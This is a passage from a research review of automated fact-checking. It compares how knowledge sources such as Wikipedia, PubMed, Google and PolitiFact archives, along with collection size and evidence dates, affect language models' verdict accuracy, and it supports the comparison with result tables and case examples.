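The debate statements are an exception. Google has the best score in that column, 26%, but the system reached it by answering "supported" to about three-quarters of the statements, including roughly seven in ten of the false ones, and refuting none. It probably took pages that quote a politician as evidence that the politician's statement was true. Stammbach and colleagues suggest removing quotations from a news collection for a similar purpose.

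Searching all four sources together beat the best single source by one or two points on three sets of claims and lost to it by one to seven points on the others. One SciFact claim is that transplanting a patient's own stem cells causes more infections than a particular antibody treatment. When the system searched only abstracts, it found the trial that reported fewer infections, and it refuted the claim. When it searched all four sources, Google previews about other transplant drugs scored higher and pushed the trial out of the top five sentences, so the system answered "not enough information". Only five sentences reach the judge, so sentences from every added source compete for those five places. Current models can read far more text, which should reduce this problem, but related, inconclusive passages still mislead them.

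Someone choosing a knowledge base for new claims usually has no correct labels to test it with, so Stammbach and colleagues checked whether the system's own scores could predict accuracy. The BM25 score of the best document did not, with a correlation of −0.05 across sources and claim sets. Scientific abstracts, for instance, got high BM25 scores on nearly everything. The evidence classifier's score was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.49. Choosing the source with the highest average evidence score for each set of claims found the best source in five cases out of six and gave an average accuracy of 51%, slightly above that of the pooled sources.

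However, the score only helps to choose between sources. The highest score in the experiment, 0.59, was for Google on the debate statements, where the system called most false statements true. Choosing a source separately for each claim also worked worse on average than choosing one for the whole set, because the system gave firm verdicts too often.

The experiment probably exaggerates the advantage of a matching source, because FEVER's claims came from Wikipedia and SciFact's from research articles. The trial that refuted the stem-cell claim was also the article the claim came from. The size of the effect also depends on the software. When Stammbach and colleagues repeated the test with a different FEVER system, abstracts beat Wikipedia on SciFact by 46% to 41%, instead of 60% to 39%. With 300 claims, a five-point gap could be chance.

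The classifiers are also old. Both are versions of RoBERTa, a model from 2019, and are much weaker than current language models at reading evidence. The source still matters in newer experiments, but the differences are harder to interpret because a modern model can often answer without any source.

### Health claims on PubMed, Wikipedia and Google

Vladika and Matthes (2024), in *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, ran a similar comparison for medicine. They searched 20.6 million PubMed abstracts, 6.6 million Wikipedia articles from May 2023, and Google. The software chose the ten best documents and then the ten best sentences, and a classifier that had not been trained on these claims gave the verdict. For Google, the classifier read the previews of the top ten results.

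Vladika and Matthes used four claim sets. SciFact and PubMedQA are specialised, and PubMedQA turns the findings of research abstracts into yes-or-no questions. HealthFC and CoVERT are closer to what the public asks. HealthFC contains ordinary users' questions, such as whether vitamin C prevents colds, with answers from medical experts, and CoVERT contains health claims from Twitter. Vladika and Matthes left out every claim labelled "not enough information" because the sets define that label differently.

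They measured F1, which combines two numbers. Precision is the share of the system's "supported" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the truly supported claims that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, with embedding search for PubMed and Wikipedia. The bottom row is calculated from the number of supported claims in each set and does not come from the study.

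| Evidence | SciFact | PubMedQA | HealthFC | CoVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 76.8 | 74.5 | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Wikipedia | 75.4 | 73.2 | 76.5 | 82.5 |
| Google previews | 82.7 | 78.5 | 74.5 | 72.3 |
| Evidence supplied with the claims | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.9 | 83.4 |
| "Supported" for every claim | 79.4 | 76.6 | 76.4 | 85.7 |

Vladika and Matthes conclude that PubMed suits specialised claims and Wikipedia suits everyday ones. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. PubMed's lead on the specialised sets is less than two points. More seriously, a program that ignored all evidence and always answered "supported" would do about as well as the system does with either source, or better. On CoVERT, 198 of the 264 claims are supported, so the program's precision would be 0.75, its recall 1, and its F1 2 × 0.75 / 1.75 = 0.857. With Wikipedia as its source, the real system called about 100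 of HealthFC's 125 refuted claims "supported".

Another explanation for Google's high scores on SciFact and PubMedQA is that it can find the published sentence a claim came from. On claims that members of the public wrote, Google scored lower than Wikipedia.

Individual cases show more of how the sources differ. The system answered "supported" to the question of whether ginkgo extract relieves tinnitus after finding a 1998 PubMed abstract that describes ginkgo as a treatment for several symptoms, including tinnitus. According to Wikipedia's article, systematic reviews, which pool all the good studies on a question, found no evidence of a benefit. Wikipedia favors such reviews over single studies, which helps with common health questions. The phrase "systematic review" appeared 89 times in the Wikipedia evidence for HealthFC's 327 claims.

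The system answered the vitamin C question correctly using Wikipedia, which quoted a review from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. The PubMed sentence that misled the system also came from a Cochrane review. It said patients might try vitamin C because it affected how long colds lasted and how severe they were, but the question was about prevention. PubMed contained good evidence, but the search picked the wrong sentence from it.

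Wikipedia failed on narrower claims. One was that macrolides, a family of antibiotics, protect against heart attacks. A PubMed abstract refuted this by reporting a higher risk of heart attack with these drugs. The Wikipedia passage described the chemical structure of macrolides, and the system answered "supported". In the experiment of Stammbach and colleagues, a passage like that would usually have led to "not enough information". Vladika and Matthes's system had only two labels, so it gave a wrong verdict when the collection lacked the evidence.

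### An archive that already holds the answer

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested how well 15 language models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek reproduce PolitiFact's ratings of 6,137 claims it checked between 2007 and October 2024. PolitiFact uses a six-point scale: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and "pants on fire". Some models answered directly, some were "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering, and some could search the web.

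DeVerna and colleagues also tested all the models with an archive of 24,451 PolitiFact articles, which GPT-3.5 had summarised. For each claim, an embedding search gave the model the three, six or nine closest summaries. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, so rare ratings count as much as common ones. The archive columns show results with six summaries.

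| Model | Claim only | Web search | Archive | Web search and archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 | – |
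| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

Without help, the models did poorly. GPT-4o gave the right rating for 27% of the claims, fewer than the 31% it would have got by answering "false" every time. The task is hard partly because the line between ratings such as "half true" and "mostly false" is a matter of editorial judgement. Where reasoning helped, it added about 0.06 on average, but Gemini's reasoning model did slightly worse than its standard one. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones probably store more knowledge.

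With web search, GPT-4o gained 0.50, while Google's Gemini models lost a little and almost never cited a page. GPT-4o's gain calls for some caution, because in 46% of its answers with search it linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. Those articles contained the answers that DeVerna and colleagues were marking it against.

The archive improved macro F1 by 233% on average, and DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models reason well enough once they have the right information, and that their main weakness is access to it. The experiment cannot show this, because the archive covered the claims in the test and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The search placed the right summary among the first six for 98% of claims. A model that only recognised the matching summary and copied its verdict would have scored very well without any reasoning.

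The result therefore shows the value of complete coverage. An archive that holds a verdict on every claim lets even a cheap model reproduce those verdicts, but this is little evidence of how the model would handle a claim that nobody has checked. The closest cases in the study are the small share of claims for which the search missed the right summary. A careful system would usually answer "not enough information" there, and the models were told they could, but they often gave a rating anyway. DeVerna and colleagues also note that they did not test breaking news.

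Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, built a resource called PrimeFacts that comes closer to separating the evidence in a fact-check from its verdict. They collected 13,106 PolitiFact articles and deleted the sentences that state the verdict. They then extracted evidence from what remained in three ways:

- They copied the sentences in which the journalist links to a source, about four per article.
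- A language model rewrote each of those sentences so that it makes sense alone. "He took office in 2019" might become a sentence that names Volodymyr Zelenskyy and his office.
- A language model read the whole article and chose the same number of key facts itself.

Other models then judged each claim from these facts alone. They did best with facts that a model had chosen. With those facts, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) reached a macro F1 of 0.81 on separating true from false claims and 0.42 on a five-point scale. With the journalists' linked sentences, it scored 0.68 and 0.28. Always choosing the most common label would give 0.39 and 0.10.

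In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, a model of similar size from the same family, Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters, scored 0.84 on six ratings when given a summary paragraph and the verdict for each claim. The claims, scales and prompts differ, so the gap between 0.84 and 0.42 is not an exact measure of the verdict's effect. But it suggests that much of the archive's benefit came from the label at the end of the summary, and that a model reading the journalists' evidence without that label often cannot recover the rating they chose.

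Even this test favors the archive, because each claim was judged on facts from its own fact-check, for which a journalist had already gathered the relevant evidence. Sahitaj and colleagues want such facts to help with new claims, and they tested whether a word search could find the relevant ones among the facts from all the articles. They scored the search by the position of the first relevant fact, where 1 means that it always came first. The search scored 0.43 with the linked sentences, up to 0.59 with the rewritten ones, and up to 0.88 with the facts chosen by a model. But "relevant" again meant facts from the claim's own article, and some of the chosen facts may repeat the claim's wording. A better test of an archive's use for new claims would remove each claim's own article and check whether the rest of the archive has enough evidence to judge the claim.

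### Filling the gaps from the web

A system can also keep a small, trusted collection and go elsewhere only when the collection has nothing to say. Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval*, did this with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, for example "Barack Obama – birthplace – Hawaii". They used DBpedia, whose facts come largely from Wikipedia. The system works as follows:

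1. It identifies the people, places and things that the claim names and looks up every fact in the graph that directly involves them.
2. It keeps the five most relevant facts, and a model gives a verdict.
3. If the verdict is "not enough information", a language model rewrites the claim as three to five search queries for Google.
4. It keeps the five most relevant previews from up to 100 results, and a model gives the final verdict.

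Kolli and colleagues tested it on 1,000 FEVER claims whose correct label was "supported" or "refuted".

| Evidence for GPT-4o mini | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.801 |
| Knowledge graph only | 0.944 | 0.734 | 0.826 |
| Web only | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| Graph first, then web | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.917 |

With the graph alone, the system's verdicts were usually right, but it missed many claims. Adding web search solved most of that problem. Adding the graph to web search barely changed accuracy, and the difference between 0.917 and 0.909 could easily be chance on 1,000 claims. In practice, the graph helps by making a web search unnecessary for most claims. In one configuration, the system searched the web for about 23% of them.

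Stammbach and colleagues' earlier system was almost useless on FEVER claims without evidence. As the top row shows, GPT-4o mini, a small model, reached 0.801 from memory, and the knowledge graph added only 0.025. FEVER's claims are about popular subjects, and the graph and the web could contribute quite different amounts on obscure ones.

The test also left out the claims for which a fallback matters most. When Kolli and colleagues included FEVER's "not enough information" claims, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.2%. They argue that many of those labels no longer fit when a system can search the web, because FEVER's annotators could use only Wikipedia. To check this, they asked two people to judge the evidence their system had found for 150 of these claims. For more than 70% of the claims, at least one person judged the evidence good enough.

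This is a reasonable sign that the web settles some claims that Wikipedia cannot. But the share is probably too high, because one favourable opinion was enough to count a claim and the sample contained only claims for which the system reported finding evidence. The two people also agreed only moderately. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes evidence always exists somewhere, so the system has no proper way to report that there is none.

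Another remedy is to make the trusted collection itself more complete. *No Need to Be a Know-It-All*, a 2026 conference paper by Qudus, Pokharel and colleagues, does this for Wikidata, the knowledge graph that Wikipedia's volunteers also maintain. In the paper's example, the part of the graph shown has entries for Anne Frank, her parents Edith and Otto and her sister Margot, but lacks the links that say Edith and Otto were married and the girls were their children. Wikipedia's article on Edith Frank states these facts in its text.

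The program ShallKnow collects the Wikipedia articles on the people and things in the claims, along with the articles they link to. A language model condenses each article, and extraction software turns the sentences into facts that fit the graph. If this yields too few facts, the language model extracts more. For 3,238 people and things, the program produced 160,452 facts in about 85 hours, and filters then removed duplicates and facts of the wrong type. Two experts checked random samples of 100 facts and judged 86% correct where the relation was already in Wikidata and 89% correct where it was new.

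Qudus and colleagues then tested ten methods on the enlarged graph, all of which score a claim by the routes connecting its subject and object. For instance, a route from Edith Frank to Anne through Otto makes it more likely that Edith was Anne's mother. They measured the probability that a method scores a random true claim above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method. The biggest gain was from 0.510 to 0.749. On another set of claims, a method that combines several others rose from 0.813 to 0.912. On a third set, whose claims were already well connected in the graph, the methods gained little or nothing.

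The extra facts raised the scores of true claims for most relations but made much less difference to false ones. Qudus and colleagues expected this, since encyclopedias and graphs seldom record what is false. More than one in ten of the added facts were wrong, so a larger graph also contains a few new paths that support false claims. The program picked its articles by looking at the claims in the test, which takes less work than preparing a graph for whatever people might ask.

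Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*, replaced the whole collection. Their system splits a claim into simpler ones, lists the original sources most likely to settle each, such as official records, and asks Google's AI Mode, which summarises search results, for dated evidence. Gemma 3, a Google model of modest size with 27 billion parameters, then gives the verdict.

They compared this with the evidence that came with three benchmarks: AVeriTeC; CoverBench, a set of complex claims from many fields; and FACTors, a collection of fact-checkers' claims. With the benchmarks' evidence, the system was right on 78.0%, 72.9% and 87.0% of claims. Eldifrawi and colleagues then removed 375 claims for which three models, given the web evidence, agreed on a verdict that contradicted the benchmark's label. On the remaining claims, accuracy was 88%, 81% and 91.4% with the benchmarks' evidence,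 and 89.4%, 82.9% and 91.9% with web evidence.

Searching the web thus raised the score by between half a point and two points, but the comparison is biased towards the web, because the removed claims were ones where web evidence counted against the system. Eldifrawi and colleagues removed them because they considered the web evidence better, and three people who looked at 100 of the cases mostly agreed. Some benchmark evidence was clearly out of date. For example, AVeriTeC's material on ivermectin as a Covid-19 treatment dated from before the main trials, whose results the web search found. But a search run years later also returns pages that no checker could have read when the claim was new.

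Other removed claims show only that two sources differ. One CoverBench claim gives the height of the Japanese footballer Kenzo Nambu as 1.72 metres, but Google's summary gave 1.73, and all three models labelled the claim false.

For 63 of CoverBench's 733 claims, most of the models chose the benchmark's own evidence over anything the web search had found. Eldifrawi and colleagues concluded that no web search could settle these claims, because they concern particular people or companies about which nothing is publicly available. Their example is the claim that net interest expense rose by 1.0% between 2017 and 2018. Google's summary gave the interest paid by the US government, which rose by about 16%, and the revenue of a Canadian university.

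The benchmark's evidence is an extract from the accounts of a cruise company that took delivery of the ship *Norwegian Bliss* in April 2018. Its net interest expense rose 1.0%, from $267.8 million in 2017 to $270.4 million in 2018, so the claim is true. The company, Norwegian Cruise Line, is listed and publishes its annual accounts, but the web search failed because the claim does not name the company. Some of the 63 claims may depend on private records, but this one could have been checked on the web if it had included the company's name, and a wider knowledge base would not have helped.

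## Experiments that make the knowledge base larger

A larger knowledge base contains evidence for more claims, but also more passages that resemble the evidence without settling the claim. These compete with the evidence to be among the few passages given to the judge, as they did when Stammbach and colleagues pooled four sources.

Suppose one in every 20,000 irrelevant passages scores higher than the passage that settles a claim. In a collection of 5,000 passages, the right one will usually come first. In a collection of 500,000, about 25 passages will rank above it, and in one of 20 million, about 1,000 will. A judge that reads the top eight passages would probably miss the evidence in both larger collections. A re-ranker can help only if the initial search puts the right passage on the shortlist.

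### SciFact with a hundred times as many abstracts

In *SCIFACT-OPEN*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) enlarged SciFact's collection from about 5,000 abstracts to 500,000 and tested systems on 279 of SciFact's claims. They drew the new abstracts at random from 6.5 million articles in medicine and biology. For each claim, a system had to find every abstract that supports or refutes it and label each one correctly.

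The researchers could not check all 139.5 million claim-abstract pairs by hand, so they took the 250 most confident predictions from each of four systems, which gave 732 distinct pairs. Annotators with biology degrees found evidence in 251 of these. Together with the 209 pairs already known from SciFact, this made 460 pairs with evidence. All unchecked pairs were treated as irrelevant.

In the table, precision and recall are calculated over pairs of claim and abstract, not over verdicts. The second column gives the number of irrelevant abstracts per relevant one in each system's training data.

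| System | Irrelevant abstracts in training | Precision, small → large | Recall, small → large | F1, small → large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerT5erini | 0 | 64.0 → 25.0 | 73.0 → 67.2 | 68.2 → 36.4 |
| ParagraphJoint | 10 | 75.8 → 54.7 | 63.5 → 46.5 | 69.1 → 50.3 |
| MultiVerS, version 1 | 10 | 63.0 → 49.6 | 73.0 → 53.0 | 67.6 → 51.3 |
| MultiVerS, version 2 | 20 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 71.2 → 40.7 | 72.5 → 52.4 |

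VerT5erini still found two-thirds of the evidence, but three out of four abstracts it presented as evidence were irrelevant. The second version of MultiVerS, the best system, was as precise as before but missed almost 60% of the evidence. Training probably explains the difference. VerT5erini had little training in rejecting abstracts, which mattered less when most of the 5,000 abstracts were plainly off the subject. MultiVerS had so much of this training that it also rejected unfamiliar evidence.

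Some of the loss may come from the change of texts rather than their number, since all these systems were trained on the small collection. The scoring also favours systems that helped to choose the pairs for checking. When Wadden and colleagues left out each system's own contributions, F1 fell by about 15% for three of the four systems and by 1.5% for the fourth, the second version of MultiVerS.

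### What the extra abstracts contain

The larger collection more than doubled the known evidence, but half of the total belonged to only 34 of the 279 claims. The claim "Obesity is determined in part by genetic factors" gained 19 abstracts, while most claims gained none, including one about the effect of blocking the enzyme HDAC6 in mice with a particular tumour mutation. The claims that gained at least four abstracts were shorter and named more widely studied things. A PubMed search for one of those names typically returned 198,000 articles, compared with 49,000 for names in the claims that gained nothing.

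For a niche claim, making the knowledge base a hundred times larger mostly adds competing passages. On the less-studied claims, 21% of VerT5erini's findings were right, compared with 32% on the well-studied ones. Overlooking evidence also matters more for the less-studied claims. A system that overlooks most of 19 abstracts on obesity can still reach the right verdict, but 125 of the claims had only one abstract with evidence, and a system that misses it has no evidence for its verdict.

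The evidence often fits the claim loosely. Annotators compared the specificity of the claim and the abstract in 206 pairs and found a mismatch in 91 (44%). The abstract was narrower than the claim in 53 pairs, broader in 18 and about a closely related subject in 20. For example, one claim says that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals, and an abstract reports longer survival at teaching centres for women with gynaecological cancer. SciFact-Open follows FEVER in counting support for a special case as support for the general claim, so this pair gets the label "supports". A user who sees only that label would think the evidence applies more broadly than it does.

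Of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had one that supported the claim and another that refuted it. Many of these conflicts arise because some abstracts are more specific than others. Most of the evidence refutes the claim that drinking alcohol reduces the risk of cancer, but one abstract suggests that it may reduce the risk of thyroid cancer. On the claim that weight-loss surgery harms mental health, one abstract reports more self-harm after the operation and another reports fewer depressive symptoms. A small collection with only one of these abstracts would give a clear verdict. The larger collection makes the task harder because it represents the research more faithfully.

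A larger collection will also contain more papers about the same trial, since researchers often publish a main report and then further analyses. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models count such papers as separate evidence. One claim was that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. The model first received the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a different trial, ARISE.

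When asked which of the two came from an independent trial, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But when it had to judge the combined evidence in a separate task, it marked the later STRIVE paper as independent corroboration in all five attempts. It made the same mistake on claims about an asthma drug and a kidney drug, although it handled exact copies of a passage correctly.

On two further claims, GPT-5.5 had counted papers from the same trial as independent evidence in four of five attempts. Instructing it to group papers by trial removed this error, and it still gave credit to independent trials. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, kept making the error in every attempt. The study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is, because it covers 14 hand-picked claims, only five of which test this error in isolation. The verdict may still be right despite the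 miscount. The miscount matters most when trials disagree, because three papers from one trial can seem to outweigh a single paper from another.

### Newer models on PubMed

Saqlain (2026, *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*) gave two small Google Gemini models access to all of PubMed and tested them on 100 SciFact claims. The table shows the percentage of claims they labeled correctly.

| Evidence | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
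|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 59 |
| One search with the claim as the query | 53 | 49 |
| Up to four searches with the model's own queries | 62 | 62 |
| The abstracts that SciFact's annotators used | 86 | 79 |

A single search found one of the annotators' abstracts for only four of the 64 claims that were supported or refuted, and the models' own queries found one for 19% or 20%. PubMed's search normally requires every query word to appear, so it handles a short query such as "chenodeoxycholic acid energy expenditure" much better than a full sentence. The low rates therefore reflect the search tool as well as the size of PubMed.

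With 100 claims, the differences between the first three rows could be due to chance. The gap to the last row is too large for that, but it probably overstates the effect of poor retrieval, because SciFact's labels refer to particular abstracts and a model that reads those abstracts has an advantage over one that finds other good papers. When the models that wrote their own queries had not found the annotators' abstract, they still got 75% of the supported and refuted claims right, either from other papers or from memory.

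*When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) found a similar gap on 1,752 health claims from five benchmarks. Language models that gave only a label reached a macro F1 of 0.331 without evidence, 0.343 with abstracts retrieved from PubMed, and 0.648 with the benchmarks' own evidence. Smaller classifiers scored 0.547 without the retrieved abstracts and 0.386 with them. When given the abstracts, three of these classifiers changed right answers to wrong ones about twice as often as they changed wrong answers to right ones.

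The effect varied by benchmark and did not depend only on how often the search found the source article. For PubMedQA, the search found the source article for 90% of claims, and the language models' score rose from 0.118 to 0.502. For SciFact and HealthFC, it found none of the source articles, yet the scores rose from 0.291 to 0.486 and from 0.335 to 0.471, probably because other abstracts were useful. For PUBHEALTH, a collection of public-health claims, it found the source article for about 5%, and the score fell from 0.257 to 0.224. Checking many PUBHEALTH claims requires news reports or official guidance, so a better search of PubMed would not help with all of them.

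Better searching can recover some of the loss. In *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search*, Wang, Ma and Ni (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to search PubMed, rewarding correct verdicts, queries that combined keywords, and relevant evidence, and penalising invented citations. Accuracy rose from 80% to 90% on SciFact and from 70% to 77% on HealthFC, whose claims the model had not seen in training. The much larger GPT-5.2, with the same tools but no such training, scored 81% and 72%.

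The training covered judging as well as searching, so the gain can't be credited to search alone. The test also left out all claims labelled "not enough information", so it doesn't show whether the model can tell when PubMed has no answer.

### Growth with the evidence held fixed

In the studies so far, the texts changed in kind as well as in number. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, separated the two in a test with 500 questions about the internal documents of a fictional company. The smallest collection had 1,144 documents, including the evidence for every answerable question and documents chosen to mislead, such as ones that gave an outdated version of a decision. They then added the company's other documents in steps until there were 511,959, so every collection contained the evidence and the most misleading documents.

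The score combines whether an answer is correct with how many of the required facts it includes.

| Documents | BM25 | Embedding search | Agent that browses the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 21,614 | 64.9 | 44.2 | 62.6 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 36.0 | 50.9 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

BM25 lost about nine points on average for each tenfold increase in the size of the collection. The agent, which opened and searched files step by step, did best in the smallest collection but lost the most as the collection grew. At full size, it used up its limit of 80 model calls on 31% of the questions. Even in the smallest collection, it processed 39 times as much text per question as BM25.

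Searching a graph of the facts in a collection may hold up better as the collection grows, but the evidence is mixed. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) tested a graph method called HippoRAG 2 on novels. As the collection grew from the length of one book, ordinary search's score on complex questions fell from 58.6% to 43.2%, while HippoRAG 2's held steady. In the far larger company collection of Wang and colleagues, HippoRAG 2's score fell from 66.2 to 41.0 by the time the collection reached 131,876 documents.

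Fact-checking could lose more than question answering does, because false claims make poor search queries.

### The same claims with small and full collections

Pavlíček and colleagues checked 293 claims twice with the same search software and the same judge, a Qwen model with nine billion parameters. In the first round, the reference texts for each of the two FEVER sets were only about 50 Wikipedia passages that annotators had marked as evidence, and each AVeriTeC claim had only the questions and answers that its annotators had written.

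In the second round, the system searched all 20.8 million passages in FEVER's copy of Wikipedia or, for AVeriTeC, all the web pages in the claim's knowledge store, about 730 per claim. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts after a single search that combined word matching and embeddings.

| Claims | Tiny collection | Full collection | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (100) | 81.0 | 62.0 | −19.0 |
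| FEVER 2.0 (93) | 74.2 | 57.0 | −17.2 |
| AVeriTeC (100) | 65.0 | 36.0 | −29.0 |

On Wikipedia, the whole net loss came from claims labelled "not enough information". The system got 49 of these 65 claims right with the tiny collections and 14 with the full one. It got 101 of the 128 supported or refuted claims right in both cases, even though the search found complete evidence for 127 of them in the tiny collections and 109 in the full one. The judge must have relied on other passages, its memory or luck for some of these correct answers.

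Almost all the errors on the "not enough information" claims were firm verdicts. The full Wikipedia has pages on the subjects of these claims, and related text had already misled the judge in the tiny collections. Some of the verdicts may be correct, because annotators could have missed a relevant sentence in 5.4 million pages. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check this, so the drop measures disagreement with the labels and may exaggerate the number of mistakes.

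On AVeriTeC, most of the loss came from refuted claims. The system got 42 of the 66 right with the tiny collections and 20 with the full ones. The form of the evidence also changed here, from annotators' short answers, which sometimes state the fact-checker's conclusion, to the raw text of web pages, where the relevant lines may be hard to find.

The full collection also lacked many of the web pages that the annotators cited, and it held every cited page for only 39 of the 99 claims that had any. But accuracy fell at least as much on those 39 claims, from 26 correct to 13, as on the other 60, from 38 to 23. Missing pages therefore can't be the main explanation. The search returned passages from all the cited pages for only six of the 39.

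### More searches

A system that misses the evidence could search again, and earlier tests with the tiny collections gave it little chance to gain from this. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the full collections, using three procedures:

- A gate asks the model whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, what to search for next.
- A ledger plans up to three questions, searches for each and follows up on those that remain open.
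- An agent chooses its own searches, reads passages and decides when to stop.

The gate, the ledger and the agent did not recover the loss. The gate changed accuracy by between −2 and +3 points in one run and between +1 and +4 in another. The ledger corrected about as many verdicts as it made wrong. The agent gained 4 points on FEVER and 6 on AVeriTeC but lost 5 on FEVER 2.0. It used eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of one. It had complete evidence for 89 claims, compared with 115 for the single search, because it often found passages and then left them out.

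Differences of this size mean little, because when the researchers repeated the single search, the judge changed its verdict on 32 of the 293 claims, although all but one of its requests were identical. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and a single search scored 55.7%.

These results come from one small model, which may plan its searches badly. Saqlain's models wrote just one query for most claims, although they were allowed four. The gains from training a model to search suggest that query quality matters more than the number of queries. Extra searches also take time, which can rule them out when a checker has a deadline.

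### Missing evidence and misread evidence

When the system made an error on a claim with annotated evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues also checked whether that evidence had reached the judge. Every AVeriTeC claim has annotated evidence, including the seven labelled "not enough information", but no Wikipedia claim with that label does.

| What happened to the evidence | Errors with tiny collections | Errors with full collections |
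|---|---|---|
| Missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection but not found | 0 | 28 |
| Found but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Software failure | 4 | 2 |
| All passed to the judge | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the tiny collections, the problem was clearly in reading the evidence. The most common error was answering "not enough information" when a claim was supported or refuted. This happened 34 times, and in 33 of those cases the judge had the complete evidence. The judge itself abstained in 15 of the 33. In the other 18, it gave a firm verdict, but the system's safety rules replaced it with an abstention.

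Some of the judge's own abstentions look overly cautious. In four cases, the passages traced a claim to a satirical or fake news site, but the judge abstained because they did not describe the supposed event itself. In four others, it did not take a simple step such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage.

One safety rule caused most of the remaining loss in score. It looked for words such as "said" or "declared" and then required proof of who made the statement and when. It blocked a verdict on a claim about Nigeria, "35% of revenue goes to states", because it treated "states" as a verb. Without the safety rules, the system would have scored 71% on AVeriTeC instead of 65%.

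A larger judge model does not necessarily solve this. Pavlíček and colleagues compared ten judge models on 215 supported or refuted claims, and the models wrongly abstained on between 17 and 82 of them. The model with nine billion parameters did so least often, while versions of Qwen with 27 and 122 billion parameters wrongly abstained on 37 and 28 claims. None of the ten was among the strongest models available in 2026, and nobody checked that the passages in this test were sufficient.

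With the full collections, the judge lacked some of the annotators' evidence in 68 of the 90 errors. This probably overstates the role of missing evidence, because a claim with one missing page may have plenty of other evidence, and the system still gave the right verdict on 23 of the 60 AVeriTeC claims that lacked a cited page. The count of 20 errors with complete evidence is also uncertain, since for AVeriTeC "complete" means only that the judge received at least one passage from each cited page.

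The tests on PubMed support the same conclusion. Saqlain's two models got 38% of claims wrong when they searched for themselves. Giving them the annotators' abstracts cut the error rate by 24 points for one model and 17 for the other. The remaining errors came from misreading or from disagreement with the labels. In large collections, then, failing to retrieve the evidence is probably the larger cause of error on claims that have evidence, but reading errors remain even with a perfect search.

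The loss on Wikipedia has a different cause, because it occurred on claims for which the annotators had found no evidence. Better retrieval alone would not help and could make the loss worse by giving the judge more related text. Since the remedies differ, Pavlíček and colleagues recommend recording the evidence that reaches the judge, the judge's verdict, and the verdict after the safety rules are applied.

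## Experiments that control the date of the evidence

A knowledge base can cover the subject of a claim and still hold texts from the wrong time. Facts change, so last year's page may refute a claim that is true today. Evidence also takes time to appear, and a claim can circulate for months before anyone publishes a text that settles it. Researchers, however, usually test systems on claims that are several years old, so a search can return pages published after the claim, as happened with ivermectin in the experiment of Eldifrawi and colleagues.

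### A claim that Facebook banned and then allowed

On 8 February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that said COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". It stopped on 26 May, citing ongoing investigations into the origin of the virus and the advice of public health experts. Both dates come from the company's statement, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), and match press reports. Michigan Public (2021) reported the ban on the day it began. *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made* (Morris, 2021) described the end of the "nearly four-month ban", which came shortly after 18 scientists called for a closer look at the origin of the virus and President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate.

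Only the published evidence about the virus's origin changed between February and May. A system searching texts from February would have found health authorities rejecting the claim, while one searching texts from May would have found the question unresolved. Nothing published by May showed that the claim was true, so the best verdict then was "not enough evidence". The ban on claims that the virus was manufactured was also narrower than the wider debate, which included the possibility that a laboratory had leaked a natural virus.

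The date of this statement is easy to get wrong because Facebook first published the page on 16 April 2020 and later added new announcements above the original text. A program that goes by the publication date would place the reversal of May 2021 in April 2020. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) uses the same example and puts the ban in April 2020, about ten months too early.

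### Reference texts that change

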